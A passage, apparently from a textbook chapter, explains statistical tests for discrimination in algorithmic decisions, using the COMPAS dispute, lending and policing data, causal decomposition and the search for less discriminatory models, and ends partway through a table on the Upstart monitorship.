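Tracing a gap between groups to a rule doesn't show that the rule misjudges anyone. A lender's credit check may reject more members of one group because it overestimates their risk, or because more of them really would fail to repay. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) write in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that the main weakness of impact ratios is that they can't distinguish between these two cases.

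A real difference between groups may result from past discrimination, as when banks' refusal to lend to a group has left its members with less wealth. The tests in this section help show whether a rule measures something real, but not whether the lender should be free to act on it. In American law, that question falls under the business necessity defence.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about these tests concerns COMPAS, a score developed by the company Northpointe to predict reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

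In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above "low" as a prediction of higher risk. The table gives the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with some percentages calculated from its counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
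|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher-risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher-risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |
| Arrested again, among those rated low-risk | 35% | 29% |

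ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS score was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe pointed out that a higher-risk rating proved correct about equally often for both groups, 63 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants. This percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV), and a score satisfies predictive parity if its PPV is the same in every group. Other critics of ProPublica found that COMPAS was also calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their group.

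ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing the score as its customers, mainly judges, see it. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of a wrong rating.

The arithmetic on both sides was broadly right. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding held. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a large imbalance remained when only scores above 7 counted as high-risk, which addressed some critics' concern that the cut-off was too low.

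### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova also explained how both sides could be right. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who reoffend is pN, and the score correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect flags by (1 − p)N, the number who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

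FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly rated higher-risk | 300 | 180 |
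| Wrongly rated higher-risk | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A rule can wrongly flag a larger share of the people who don't reoffend in Group A than in the other group, even if it treats both groups the same way. Group A has more reoffenders, so the rule flags more of its members and makes more mistakes. Group A also has fewer people who don't reoffend, so those mistakes affect a larger share of them.

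A developer could equalise the false positive rates by letting the false negative rates or the PPVs differ between groups. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, with the PPV held at the white value, would raise the Black false negative rate to about 70 per cent, so most Black defendants who go on to reoffend would be classed as low risk. Letting the PPV differ somewhat between the groups, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each race, makes it much easier to balance the error rates. Chouldechova thought this preferable in at least some cases.

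Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders. A short argument shows the conflict. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If reoffenders score x on average and everyone else scores y, then

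p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x).

Suppose a risk score is calibrated in each group, meaning that of the people given a score of 0.3, for example, 30% have the predicted outcome. Suppose also that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't. Then the base rate, the share of people who have the outcome, must be the same in both groups. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone who has the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that these three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

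A more recent result shows how large the violations must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, and prove that

imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × [P(A | reoffends) − P(A | does not reoffend)].

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' scores among people with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference between their outcomes among people with the same score. Both are averages, weighted most heavily where the groups overlap. MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions, and the bracketed term measures how concentrated group A is among reoffenders.

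Across both groups in the table above, 60 per cent of people rated higher-risk and 27 per cent of those rated low-risk reoffend. Using those two figures as the scores gives a mean squared error of 0.213. Group A makes up 62.5 per cent of reoffenders and 41.7 per cent of the rest, so the total is 0.213 × 0.208, or 0.044. The unequal false positive rates account for only 0.011 of this. The other 0.033 arises because 40 per cent of people rated low-risk reoffend in group A, compared with 17 per cent in group B. Predictive parity doesn't measure this difference because it covers only people rated higher-risk.

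Elzayn and Goldin conclude that an adjustment can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another if it leaves accuracy unchanged, and that it increases total unfairness if it reduces accuracy. Better prediction reduces the total. But the terms in the total can be positive or negative, so it can be small even when its parts are large. For example, a disadvantage to group A among reoffenders can cancel out a disadvantage to group B among everyone else. This form of the identity also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. For quantities such as the cost of care, the fairness criteria do not always conflict.

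### What error rates and calibration can show

Unequal error rates are weak evidence that a score is faulty, because even a well-calibrated score will usually produce them when base rates differ. They are better evidence of which group its mistakes harm more. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives a longer sentence to everyone rated high-risk. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the races equals the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating added 12 months, ProPublica's figures would imply that Black defendants in this group served an average of about 2.6 months more than white defendants in it. If the rating instead led to drug treatment or help finding a job, the same difference in error rates would benefit the Black defendants.

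Calibration has a different weakness, because a score can be calibrated even when it leaves out useful information. The bank in an earlier example had almost no credit records for one group, so it gave every member the group's average chance of repaying. That score was calibrated, but when the cut-off was high, the bank rejected all of the group's good applicants. A lender could do the same on purpose by not collecting facts that distinguish good applicants from bad ones in one neighbourhood.

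### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares success rates across groups among the people who were accepted. If a bank holds minority applicants to a higher standard, those it accepts will repay more often than its other borrowers. A major advantage of the test is that it needs no information about anyone's qualifications.

Comparing default rates among approved borrowers can indicate discrimination where there is none. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk of default correctly and approves all applicants below 10 per cent. In group A, half the approved borrowers have a 2 per cent risk and half have a 9 per cent risk, so 5.5 per cent default on average. In group B, half have a 5 per cent risk and half have a 9 per cent risk, so 7 per cent default on average. Group A's lower default rate suggests that the lender was stricter with that group,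 even though it applied the same cut-off to both.

The test can also miss discrimination. If the lender tightened the cut-off for group B to 8 per cent, only the borrowers with a 5 per cent risk would remain. The average default rates would then look almost equal, at 5.5 and 5 per cent.

Both errors occur because the outcome test uses the average borrower, while a double standard affects applicants close to the cut-off. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a case in which comparing decision rates (the benchmark test) does not help either. Police search 71 per cent of the drivers they stop from one group and find contraband in 39 per cent of those searches. For the other group, the figures are 64 and 44 per cent. Both tests suggest bias against the first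 group, which would be correct if officers searched its members when the chance of guilt was above 30 per cent and members of the second group when it was above 35 per cent. But if guilt is easier to recognise in the second group, cut-offs of 30 per cent for the first group and 25 per cent for the second can produce the same figures, even though they disadvantage the second group.

Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test, which jointly estimates the cut-offs and the distribution of risk for each group, and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They found that the ordinary outcome test sometimes gave misleading results in practice. But their method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of risk, and the results can depend on that assumption.

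Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a simpler solution that combines the benchmark and outcome tests. They prove that when the two tests agree, their conclusion is correct, provided that one group's share of the people at each risk level steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. This condition fails in the second police example, where risk is more spread out in one group, but it held approximately in data on lending, law school, COMPAS and police searches. Across 2.8 million stops in California, the combined test found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. The combined test gives no answer when the two tests disagree, as they would for the lender above if it approved more of group A.

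### An outcome test for automated pricing

Becker's test looks for a double standard. Software that applies one cut-off to everyone doesn't have a double standard in the obvious sense, but it can still misestimate a group's risk. Coots and colleagues looked for such errors in 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 through an American online platform that approves and prices loans without human involvement. They had every variable the lender's model used.

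One study compared profits across groups, because a lender that prices each loan to match its risk should earn similar returns from every group. Comparing profits largely avoids the problem of infra-marginality, since riskier borrowers pay more. The annual return was 7.7 per cent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 9.1 per cent on loans to women and 8.3 per cent on loans to men.

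Coots and colleagues traced the differences partly to miscalibration. The lender withheld its own risk score, so they trained a model on the same variables. Their model underestimated risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. A more innocent explanation, that the lender wanted extra profit from riskier borrowers, does not fit the data. The lender's target returns did rise with risk, but the targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest, so this policy would have produced the opposite of the observed pattern.

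On this evidence, the neutral model charged women too much for the risk they posed and Black borrowers too little. Including race and sex in the model would correct both errors, but Coots and colleagues say doing so would violate fair lending law. The platform inferred race from names and addresses and sex from first names, and these inferences are sometimes wrong. The profit results also cover only people who received loans, so they can't show whether the model wrongly rejected anyone.

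### Controlling for other variables

Analysts often use regression to estimate how much a decision varies with group membership after accounting for other differences between people, such as education and experience. The estimate depends on which variables the analyst includes.

Suppose a delivery firm hiring drivers interviews all applicants with a driving licence and no others. If 90 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women who apply have one, their interview rates differ by 20 points. This gap disappears when the analyst controls for licences, because the firm treats men and women with licences alike. Drivers need licences, so leaving this variable out would make the firm look worse than it is, a mistake called omitted-variable bias.

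The employment-gap filter produces the same figures, and the difference between groups disappears when the analyst controls for employment gaps. If gaps are unrelated to performance, however, controlling for them removes the effect the analyst is trying to measure, a problem called included-variable bias. The two firms' decisions show identical patterns, so no statistical test of those decisions could distinguish the firms, and the analyst needs evidence about the job.

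The problem can become extreme with software. Coots and colleagues note that an analyst who controls for all of a model's inputs will find no effect of race if race isn't one of them. That result is correct for disparate treatment, but it doesn't show whether the model has a disparate impact.

Many control variables help predict the outcome but also partly reflect bias. ProPublica controlled for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, and reported that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher COMPAS score. Earlier crimes help predict later ones. But if police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, controlling for criminal record also removes the part of the disparity that comes from those arrests.

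### Risk-adjusted regression

In *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, Jung and colleagues (2018) propose risk-adjusted regression, which replaces the usual list of controls with a single one.

1. Use all the available information to estimate each person's risk, meaning the probability of the outcome that the decision is supposed to depend on.
2. Compare how the decision-maker treats people from different groups who have the same estimated risk.
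3. Test how far the result would change if the decision-maker knew something relevant that the records leave out.

A variable then affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. Employment gaps would drop out if they didn't predict performance, and the driving licence would stay in.

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they suspect a weapon. They frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to those for a white person.

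| Comparison | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Controls for everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Controls for estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Controls for risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for all the recorded variables made most of the disparity disappear, while controlling for the risk of having a weapon made it larger than in the raw figures. One of the variables officers recorded was "furtive movements", which correlated with race but was a poor guide to whether someone had a weapon. Among people stopped, an estimated 2.7 per cent of white people were armed, compared with 1.5 per cent of Black people and 1.7 per cent of Hispanic people.

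Jung and colleagues tested their method on artificial records they created, in which the chance of a frisk did not depend directly on race but was badly matched to risk. The true risk-adjusted odds were 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. The method recovered these figures almost exactly, while the regression with every control showed almost no disparity. In the real data, the disparities remained even when the researchers assumed that officers had seen some unrecorded sign that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

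The method works best where a decision has one clear purpose and a recorded result. A frisk is meant to find weapons, but a hiring decision may have several aims, and adding controls for the others can reintroduce included-variable bias. The disparity may also differ by level of risk. Among low-risk people, police frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk people they frisked Black people more often. A single average would hide this reversal, and Jung and colleagues note that it is legally unsettled how to treat such a pattern in disparate impact cases.

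### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Another way to separate a rule's effect from other differences is to draw a causal diagram and divide the gap between groups among its paths. The computer scientists Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim distinguish three kinds of effect. A direct effect runs from the protected attribute straight to the decision. An indirect effect runs through something the attribute influences, such as income. A spurious effect comes from something associated with the attribute but not caused by it.

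Suppose a lender approves 82 per cent of applicants from group A and 56 per cent from group B. Group B is younger, because many of its families arrived in the country recently, and the lender approves young applicants less often in both groups.

| | Share of A | Approved, A | Share of B | Approved, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older applicants | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Younger applicants | 20% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
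| All applicants | 100% | 82% | 100% | 56% |

If group B had group A's approval rate at each age, the lender would approve 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66 per cent of group B. The remaining 16-point gap between the groups is the spurious effect, which comes from age. The other 10 points, from 66 down to 56, come from the effect of group membership on people of the same age.

To divide those 10 points, the analyst has to estimate what group B's approval rate would be if its members had the incomes and savings they would have had as members of group A, with nothing else changed. If the rate would rise from 56 to 63 per cent, 7 points are indirect and 3 are direct. A loan officer who sees applicants' names could produce a direct effect, but software without access to group membership can't, provided the diagram includes all its inputs, so the software's whole gap must be indirect or spurious. The remaining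 dispute is then about which of those paths the lender can justify.

The calculation depends on the diagram being correct. It assumes that the analyst has measured every important common cause of the variables in the diagram, and that each group contains comparable people. Drawing the arrows also requires judgments that cannot be tested with the data. For example, if landlords and banks kept group B out of richer areas, neighbourhood is a consequence of group membership, and the points attributed to it are an indirect effect of discrimination. If neighbourhood is instead a background fact like age, its effect is spurious.

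A more basic objection is that race can't be a cause in the required sense. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can change a person's race while leaving the rest of their life unchanged. Jung and colleagues share some of this doubt and avoid the problem by measuring disparities without estimating an effect of race.

D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin replied in 2011 that an analyst can instead study perceived race, which an experimenter can change by changing the name on an application. Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 treating race as a bundle of elements, such as neighbourhood, dialect and skin colour, some of which can change. Others, following Judea Pearl, hold that a cause need not be something anyone could manipulate, as long as the analyst specifies clearly which variables depend on which.

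Studying perceptions of race helps least with a facially neutral rule, because the software never perceives anyone's race. Treating race as a bundle of elements is more useful, since a rule may respond to one of them. An analyst can also avoid the dispute about race by studying the effect of the rule, which an organisation can certainly change. Running the system with and without the rule shows how much of the gap the rule causes. This comparison doesn't show whether the people excluded by the rule would have performed well, so the analyst still needs a measure of outcomes.

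### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Any test that relies on recorded outcomes can fail if the records are less accurate for one group. In their analyses of COMPAS, ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to measure reoffending, but courts are concerned with crimes, whether or not they lead to arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended.

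Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 who reoffend. The police arrest 200 of the reoffenders in group A and 300 in group B, because they patrol group B's neighbourhoods more heavily. A model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, estimates the risk of reoffending at 20 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B. The true figure is 40 per cent for both, but the usual tests would not reveal the error.

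- The score is perfectly calibrated, because 20 and 30 per cent of the two groups are arrested again.
- If the court released everyone, the outcome test would suggest that it had been lenient to group B.
- If the court detained everyone with a score above 25 per cent, it would detain all of group B and none of group A, and a risk-adjusted regression would attribute the whole difference to risk.
- The false positive rates would be very unequal, but anyone who knew Chouldechova's formula could put that down to the different base rates.

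Two recent experiments show that checking a system against biased labels can hide the bias. In simulations described in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a predictor stayed calibrated to a biased label however large the bias became. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports tests of software that outlines regions of an image, using both corrupted and correct labels. On one set of photographs, as label corruption rose from 50 to 75 per cent, the gap between groups measured with the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 per cent, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0 per cent. Anyone relying on the corrupted labels would have thought the software was becoming fairer.

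Biased labels also make the model itself less fair. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative increased unfairness considerably more than leaving members of the group out of the data. Even a small share of changed labels had a noticeable effect.

The best remedy is to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on the decision-maker's attention. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't have to rely on cost data alone because they also had laboratory results. A benefits agency can inspect claimants at random, and a lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, which also reduces the selective labels problem. Both cost money, and random inspections will trouble some people the agency has no reason to suspect.

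When no single measure of the outcome is reliable, combining several may help. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a proposal by Boeschoten and colleagues to treat the true outcome as a hidden variable and estimate it statistically from these measures. For reoffending, the measures might be arrests, anonymous surveys and reports from probation officers. The method still needs an assumption about how the errors in each measure vary between groups. If all the measures overstate offending in the same group, combining them will not remove the bias.

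An analyst can also calculate how much bias in arrests would explain the whole difference between two groups' rearrest rates. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. Assuming that everyone arrested again had reoffended, the two groups would have reoffended at the same rate if the police were about 1.3 times as likely to catch a Black reoffender as a white one. People who know local policing can judge whether a disparity of that size is plausible.

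*Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026) extends this approach to cases where bias may enter at more than one stage. Records of police use of force cover only people whom officers stopped, and officers may have discriminated both in whom they encountered and in whom they stopped. The analysis varies the assumed bias at each of these two stages in turn. The data supported a finding of discrimination in the use of force after allowing for plausible discrimination in stops. As the assumed bias in encounters grew, the range of possible effects widened until it included zero. According to the paper, this is not evidence that officers did not discriminate, because the data could no longer show whether they had.

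## Justifying a rule and searching for a less discriminatory one

Even if a gap reflects a real difference between groups, an American employer must justify the rule and can lose the case if a less discriminatory alternative exists. Psychologists worked out how to justify selection tests long before machine learning. Systematic searches for alternatives are newer, because few organisations could compare hundreds of versions of a rule until software made it practical.

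### Validating a selection test

Validation means gathering evidence that a test measures something the job requires. The 1978 federal guidelines, which also contain the four-fifths rule, recognise three kinds of validation.

- Criterion validation compares people's test scores with a measure of how well they do the job, such as output or supervisors' ratings.
- Content validation shows that the test is a sample of the work itself, like a typing test for a typist.
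- Construct validation shows that the test measures an underlying trait, such as spatial reasoning, and that the trait matters in the job.

Criterion validation needs a large sample. Suppose an employer tests 50 new workers and a year later finds a correlation of 0.25 between their scores and their output. If the test were useless, chance would still produce a correlation that strong about 8 per cent of the time, so the study proves little. With 200 workers, chance would produce it less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Small samples therefore make it hard for small employers to prove that a test is valid, and for their applicants to prove that it has an unequal effect.

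Content validation avoids this problem, but it suits only tests that closely resemble the work. Under the guidelines, it cannot be the main support for a test of general intelligence. Construct validation can support such a test, but the employer has to prove two links instead of one.

The employment-gap filter would be hard to justify under any of the three. A gap is not a sample of an applicant's work. The employer could argue that a gap indicates faded skills, but would need evidence that skills fade within six months and that the job depends on them. Comparing the performance of workers with and without gaps would also be difficult, because the filter rejected every recent applicant with a gap and the employer therefore has no recent hires with gaps.

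According to Kim and Eisler, the Supreme Court put business necessity into practice in *Albemarle Paper Company v. Moody* (1975) by requiring employers to validate tests against job performance. The company had compared workers' test scores with supervisors' rankings. The Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied. Another problem was that the study covered experienced white workers, mostly in senior jobs, whereas the applicants who took the tests were younger and often not white. A model trained on managers' ratings of current staff is open to both criticisms.

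### Why accuracy does not establish necessity

An employer with a predictive model may argue more simply that the model is accurate, but an accuracy figure means little without a comparison. In the original example of 400 women and 600 men, the employment-gap filter makes the right decision about 564 of the 1,000 applicants, or 56 per cent, whereas accepting everyone would be the right decision for 600.

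A model can also accurately predict the wrong outcome. The earlier model that predicts three years of unbroken service might be right 85 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that the employer needs the model unless interruptions harm the work. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied likewise predicted cost accurately when the aim was to find the sickest patients.

A defence based on accuracy therefore needs a separate argument for the target the model predicts. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that courts should make companies justify their definition of good performance, since a company could define it so narrowly that no alternative would qualify. Switching to a better target doesn't always require new data. In one of their examples, researchers reduced the disparate impact of models that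 select American taxpayers for audit by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had cheated.

### Model multiplicity

Even a well-chosen target rarely has a single best model. Imagine ten loan applicants, five men and five women, of whom three men and three women would repay. One model's only mistakes are rejecting two women who would repay. Another's only mistakes are rejecting one woman and one man who would repay. Both models are 80 per cent accurate, but the first approves three men and one woman, while the second approves two of each. These are two of the 45 ways to make exactly two mistakes about ten people.

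Researchers call this model multiplicity. Black and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if their test performance differs by less than a margin suited to the context. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes models that reach their predictions in different ways from models that make different predictions about the same people. Only a difference in predictions can change the gap between groups. Developers who compare models on accuracy alone will find the one with the smallest gap only by luck, so Black and colleagues conclude that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists.

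There is less room for improvement when a model is already very accurate. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate where the limit lies. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate (the share of good applicants it accepts) minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ reflects how costly it is to accept a bad applicant. If group 1 has the higher base rate, the limit is

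U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates. For any model with a utility of U* or less, some set of decisions would be at least as useful and have no gap in selection rates.

Suppose each group has 1,000 members, 60 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of group 2 would repay, and λ is 1. A perfect model would approve 600 people in group 1 and 400 in group 2. To close that gap, it would have to make 200 mistakes, such as rejecting 200 good applicants from group 1. It would then have a utility of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90 per cent. A lender whose model is 80 per cent accurate therefore can't claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable.

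This result is weaker than it sounds because the calculation assumes that somebody knows in advance who will repay. Laufer and colleagues warn that a real model with the same properties may be hard to find or not exist.

### The steps of a search

A basic search has five steps.

1. Measure the current model's accuracy and impact ratio on data that the developers did not use to train it.
2. Train many variations. Developers can add or remove features, change hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree), or add a penalty for gaps between groups.
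3. Plot each model's accuracy against its impact ratio.
4. Discard every dominated model, meaning one that another model beats on one measure and at least equals on the other.
5. Choose among the rest, and test the choice on fresh data that played no part in the search.

In this invented example, a lender compares its current model with two alternatives. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and 1,400 of the 2,000 would repay.

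| Model | Approved, A | Approved, B | Impact ratio | Accuracy | Approved applicants who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 700 | 500 | 0.71 | 82.0% | 80 |
| X | 670 | 530 | 0.79 | 81.5% | 85 |
| Y | 680 | 560 | 0.82 | 81.6% | 104 |

Y is more accurate than X and has a higher impact ratio, so the lender would discard X at step 4. But accuracy gives equal weight to refusing a good applicant and making a bad loan. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default loses $5,000, the current model earns $720,000, X earns $690,000 and Y earns $616,000. Y therefore does not dominate X when the lender measures profit, because X reduces profit by 4 per cent and Y reduces it by 14 per cent. The lender should choose its measure before the search, so that it cannot later pick whichever one rules out the alternatives.

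*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) describes a method that searches for the model with the smallest gap among those that keep the false positive and false negative rates within separate limits. In the table, the false positive rate (the share of would-be defaulters approved) is 13.3 per cent for the current model, 14.2 per cent for X and 17.3 per cent for Y. The false negative rates, in the same order, are 20.0, 20.4 and 18.9 per cent. If the limits let each rate rise by one percentage point, X would qualify but Y would not.

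Gillis and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to search for less discriminatory linear classifiers. Because the method is exact, it can also show that no better linear classifier exists for the data, which would help a lender defend itself. In tests on consumer finance data, they found that models can discriminate unnecessarily under common conditions of use. Laufer and colleagues point out that the optimisation runs on a fixed data set, so the result may not hold for future applicants.

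### Gains that shrink on new data

The more models a developer tries, the more likely it is that the best result is due to chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true impact ratio of 0.75, but each measurement is typically off by 0.03 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will appear to have a ratio of about 0.825, which is above the four-fifths benchmark. On new applicants, its ratio will be about 0.75.

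A plaintiff with access to the company's data could build a rule that looks accurate and less discriminatory on that data but may not do as well on new applicants. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if no two applicants are identical, some rule will be perfectly accurate on one data set and have no gap in approval rates between groups on another. The rule stores the right answers for the first set and approves everyone in the second. They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected results on future applicants. A court would have to judge whether that expectation is reasonable, and should be wary if the plaintiff offers a much more complex model than the company's own.

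Laufer and colleagues also argue that data from after a model's launch is a poor basis for a court to decide whether the company did wrong. The company might have chosen arbitrarily between two models that looked identical during development, and found only later that the other would have had a smaller gap. They consider the later data more useful for deciding which model the company should use from now on.

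To test how much a simple search can reduce the gap between groups, researchers trained 10,000 variations of each of several models by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They repeatedly drew up to 100 of these models, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data and measured its gap on another. On census income data, searching 100 models reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average model. Utility rose slightly for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and fell for logistic regression. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the initial gap was tiny, no reduction was statistically significant.

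The model with the smallest gap in the first measurement often did not have the smallest gap in the second. For random forests on the census data, the search picked the model that turned out best only 30 to 37 per cent of the time. So a company that searches honestly will often reject a model that later proves fairer.

### The cost of a search

Laufer and colleagues prove that finding out whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently come very close to the smallest possible gap between groups. If the law required an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, the company would not need to find the model with the very smallest gap.

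Companies also need to know when to stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the developer keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in the gap is worth the effort. For example, suppose the true impact ratios of a lender's possible models are normally distributed around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the best of 10 models will have a ratio of about 0.78, the best of 100 about 0.80 and the best of 1,000 about 0.815, so the last 900 models add only about half as much as the first 10.

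Black and colleagues note that developers already train many models to find the most accurate one, so measuring the gap between groups for each model would add little cost. Collecting new features or more training data is expensive, but the gain in accuracy may cover the expense.

### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search on a working model concerns Upstart, the lending marketplace that employs Sharma. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of education data could disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges or Hispanic-serving institutions. Upstart disputed the findings, but that December it agreed with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

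Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where one racial minority made up at least 80 per cent of students had the same average as the others.

In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the monitor looked for less discriminatory alternatives if a group's approval rate was less than 90 per cent of the comparison group's and the gap was statistically significant. Only the approval rate for Black applicants met both conditions. The monitor found no evidence that individual variables were close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age.

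The monitor then tried many combinations of Upstart's variables and tuned the hyperparameters. An alternative had to perform about as well as the current model and not create or worsen significant gaps for other groups. It also could not predict risk much less accurately for some groups. Caro and Gillis (2024) explain that this last condition matters because reducing the gap in outcomes can make predictions less reliable for the most vulnerable borrowers.

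Upstart measures performance with a confidential error score that covers both default and early repayment. The monitor estimated that the current model's average score had a standard error of 10 points, and accepted alternatives no more than 10 points worse. The report focuses on two models.

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
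| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Both models narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants. Model 4 would have raised every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but its error was outside the monitor's limit. Model 2 was within the limit and predicted default as well as the current model did. The profit estimates probably exaggerate the cost of both alternatives, because they assume that the current model's predictions are correct, when all three models overestimated default. Nobody could check how rejected applicants would have repaid.

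In a separate experiment, the monitor trained two simpler models on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that a small loss of accuracy in development may disappear once a model is in use. But the evidence is limited because the monitor had used data from later years to decide which variables to remove.

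Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended using the search method on future versions rather than adopting Model 2. Nobody had checked whether Model 2 predicted risk less accurately for some groups, according to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024). Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 90 per cent threshold, but rejected the 10-point approach to accuracy, and the monitorship ended without agreement on that point.

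The two sides could reach different conclusions from the same results. For example, a lender might divide its data into five parts and measure each model's error on each part.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
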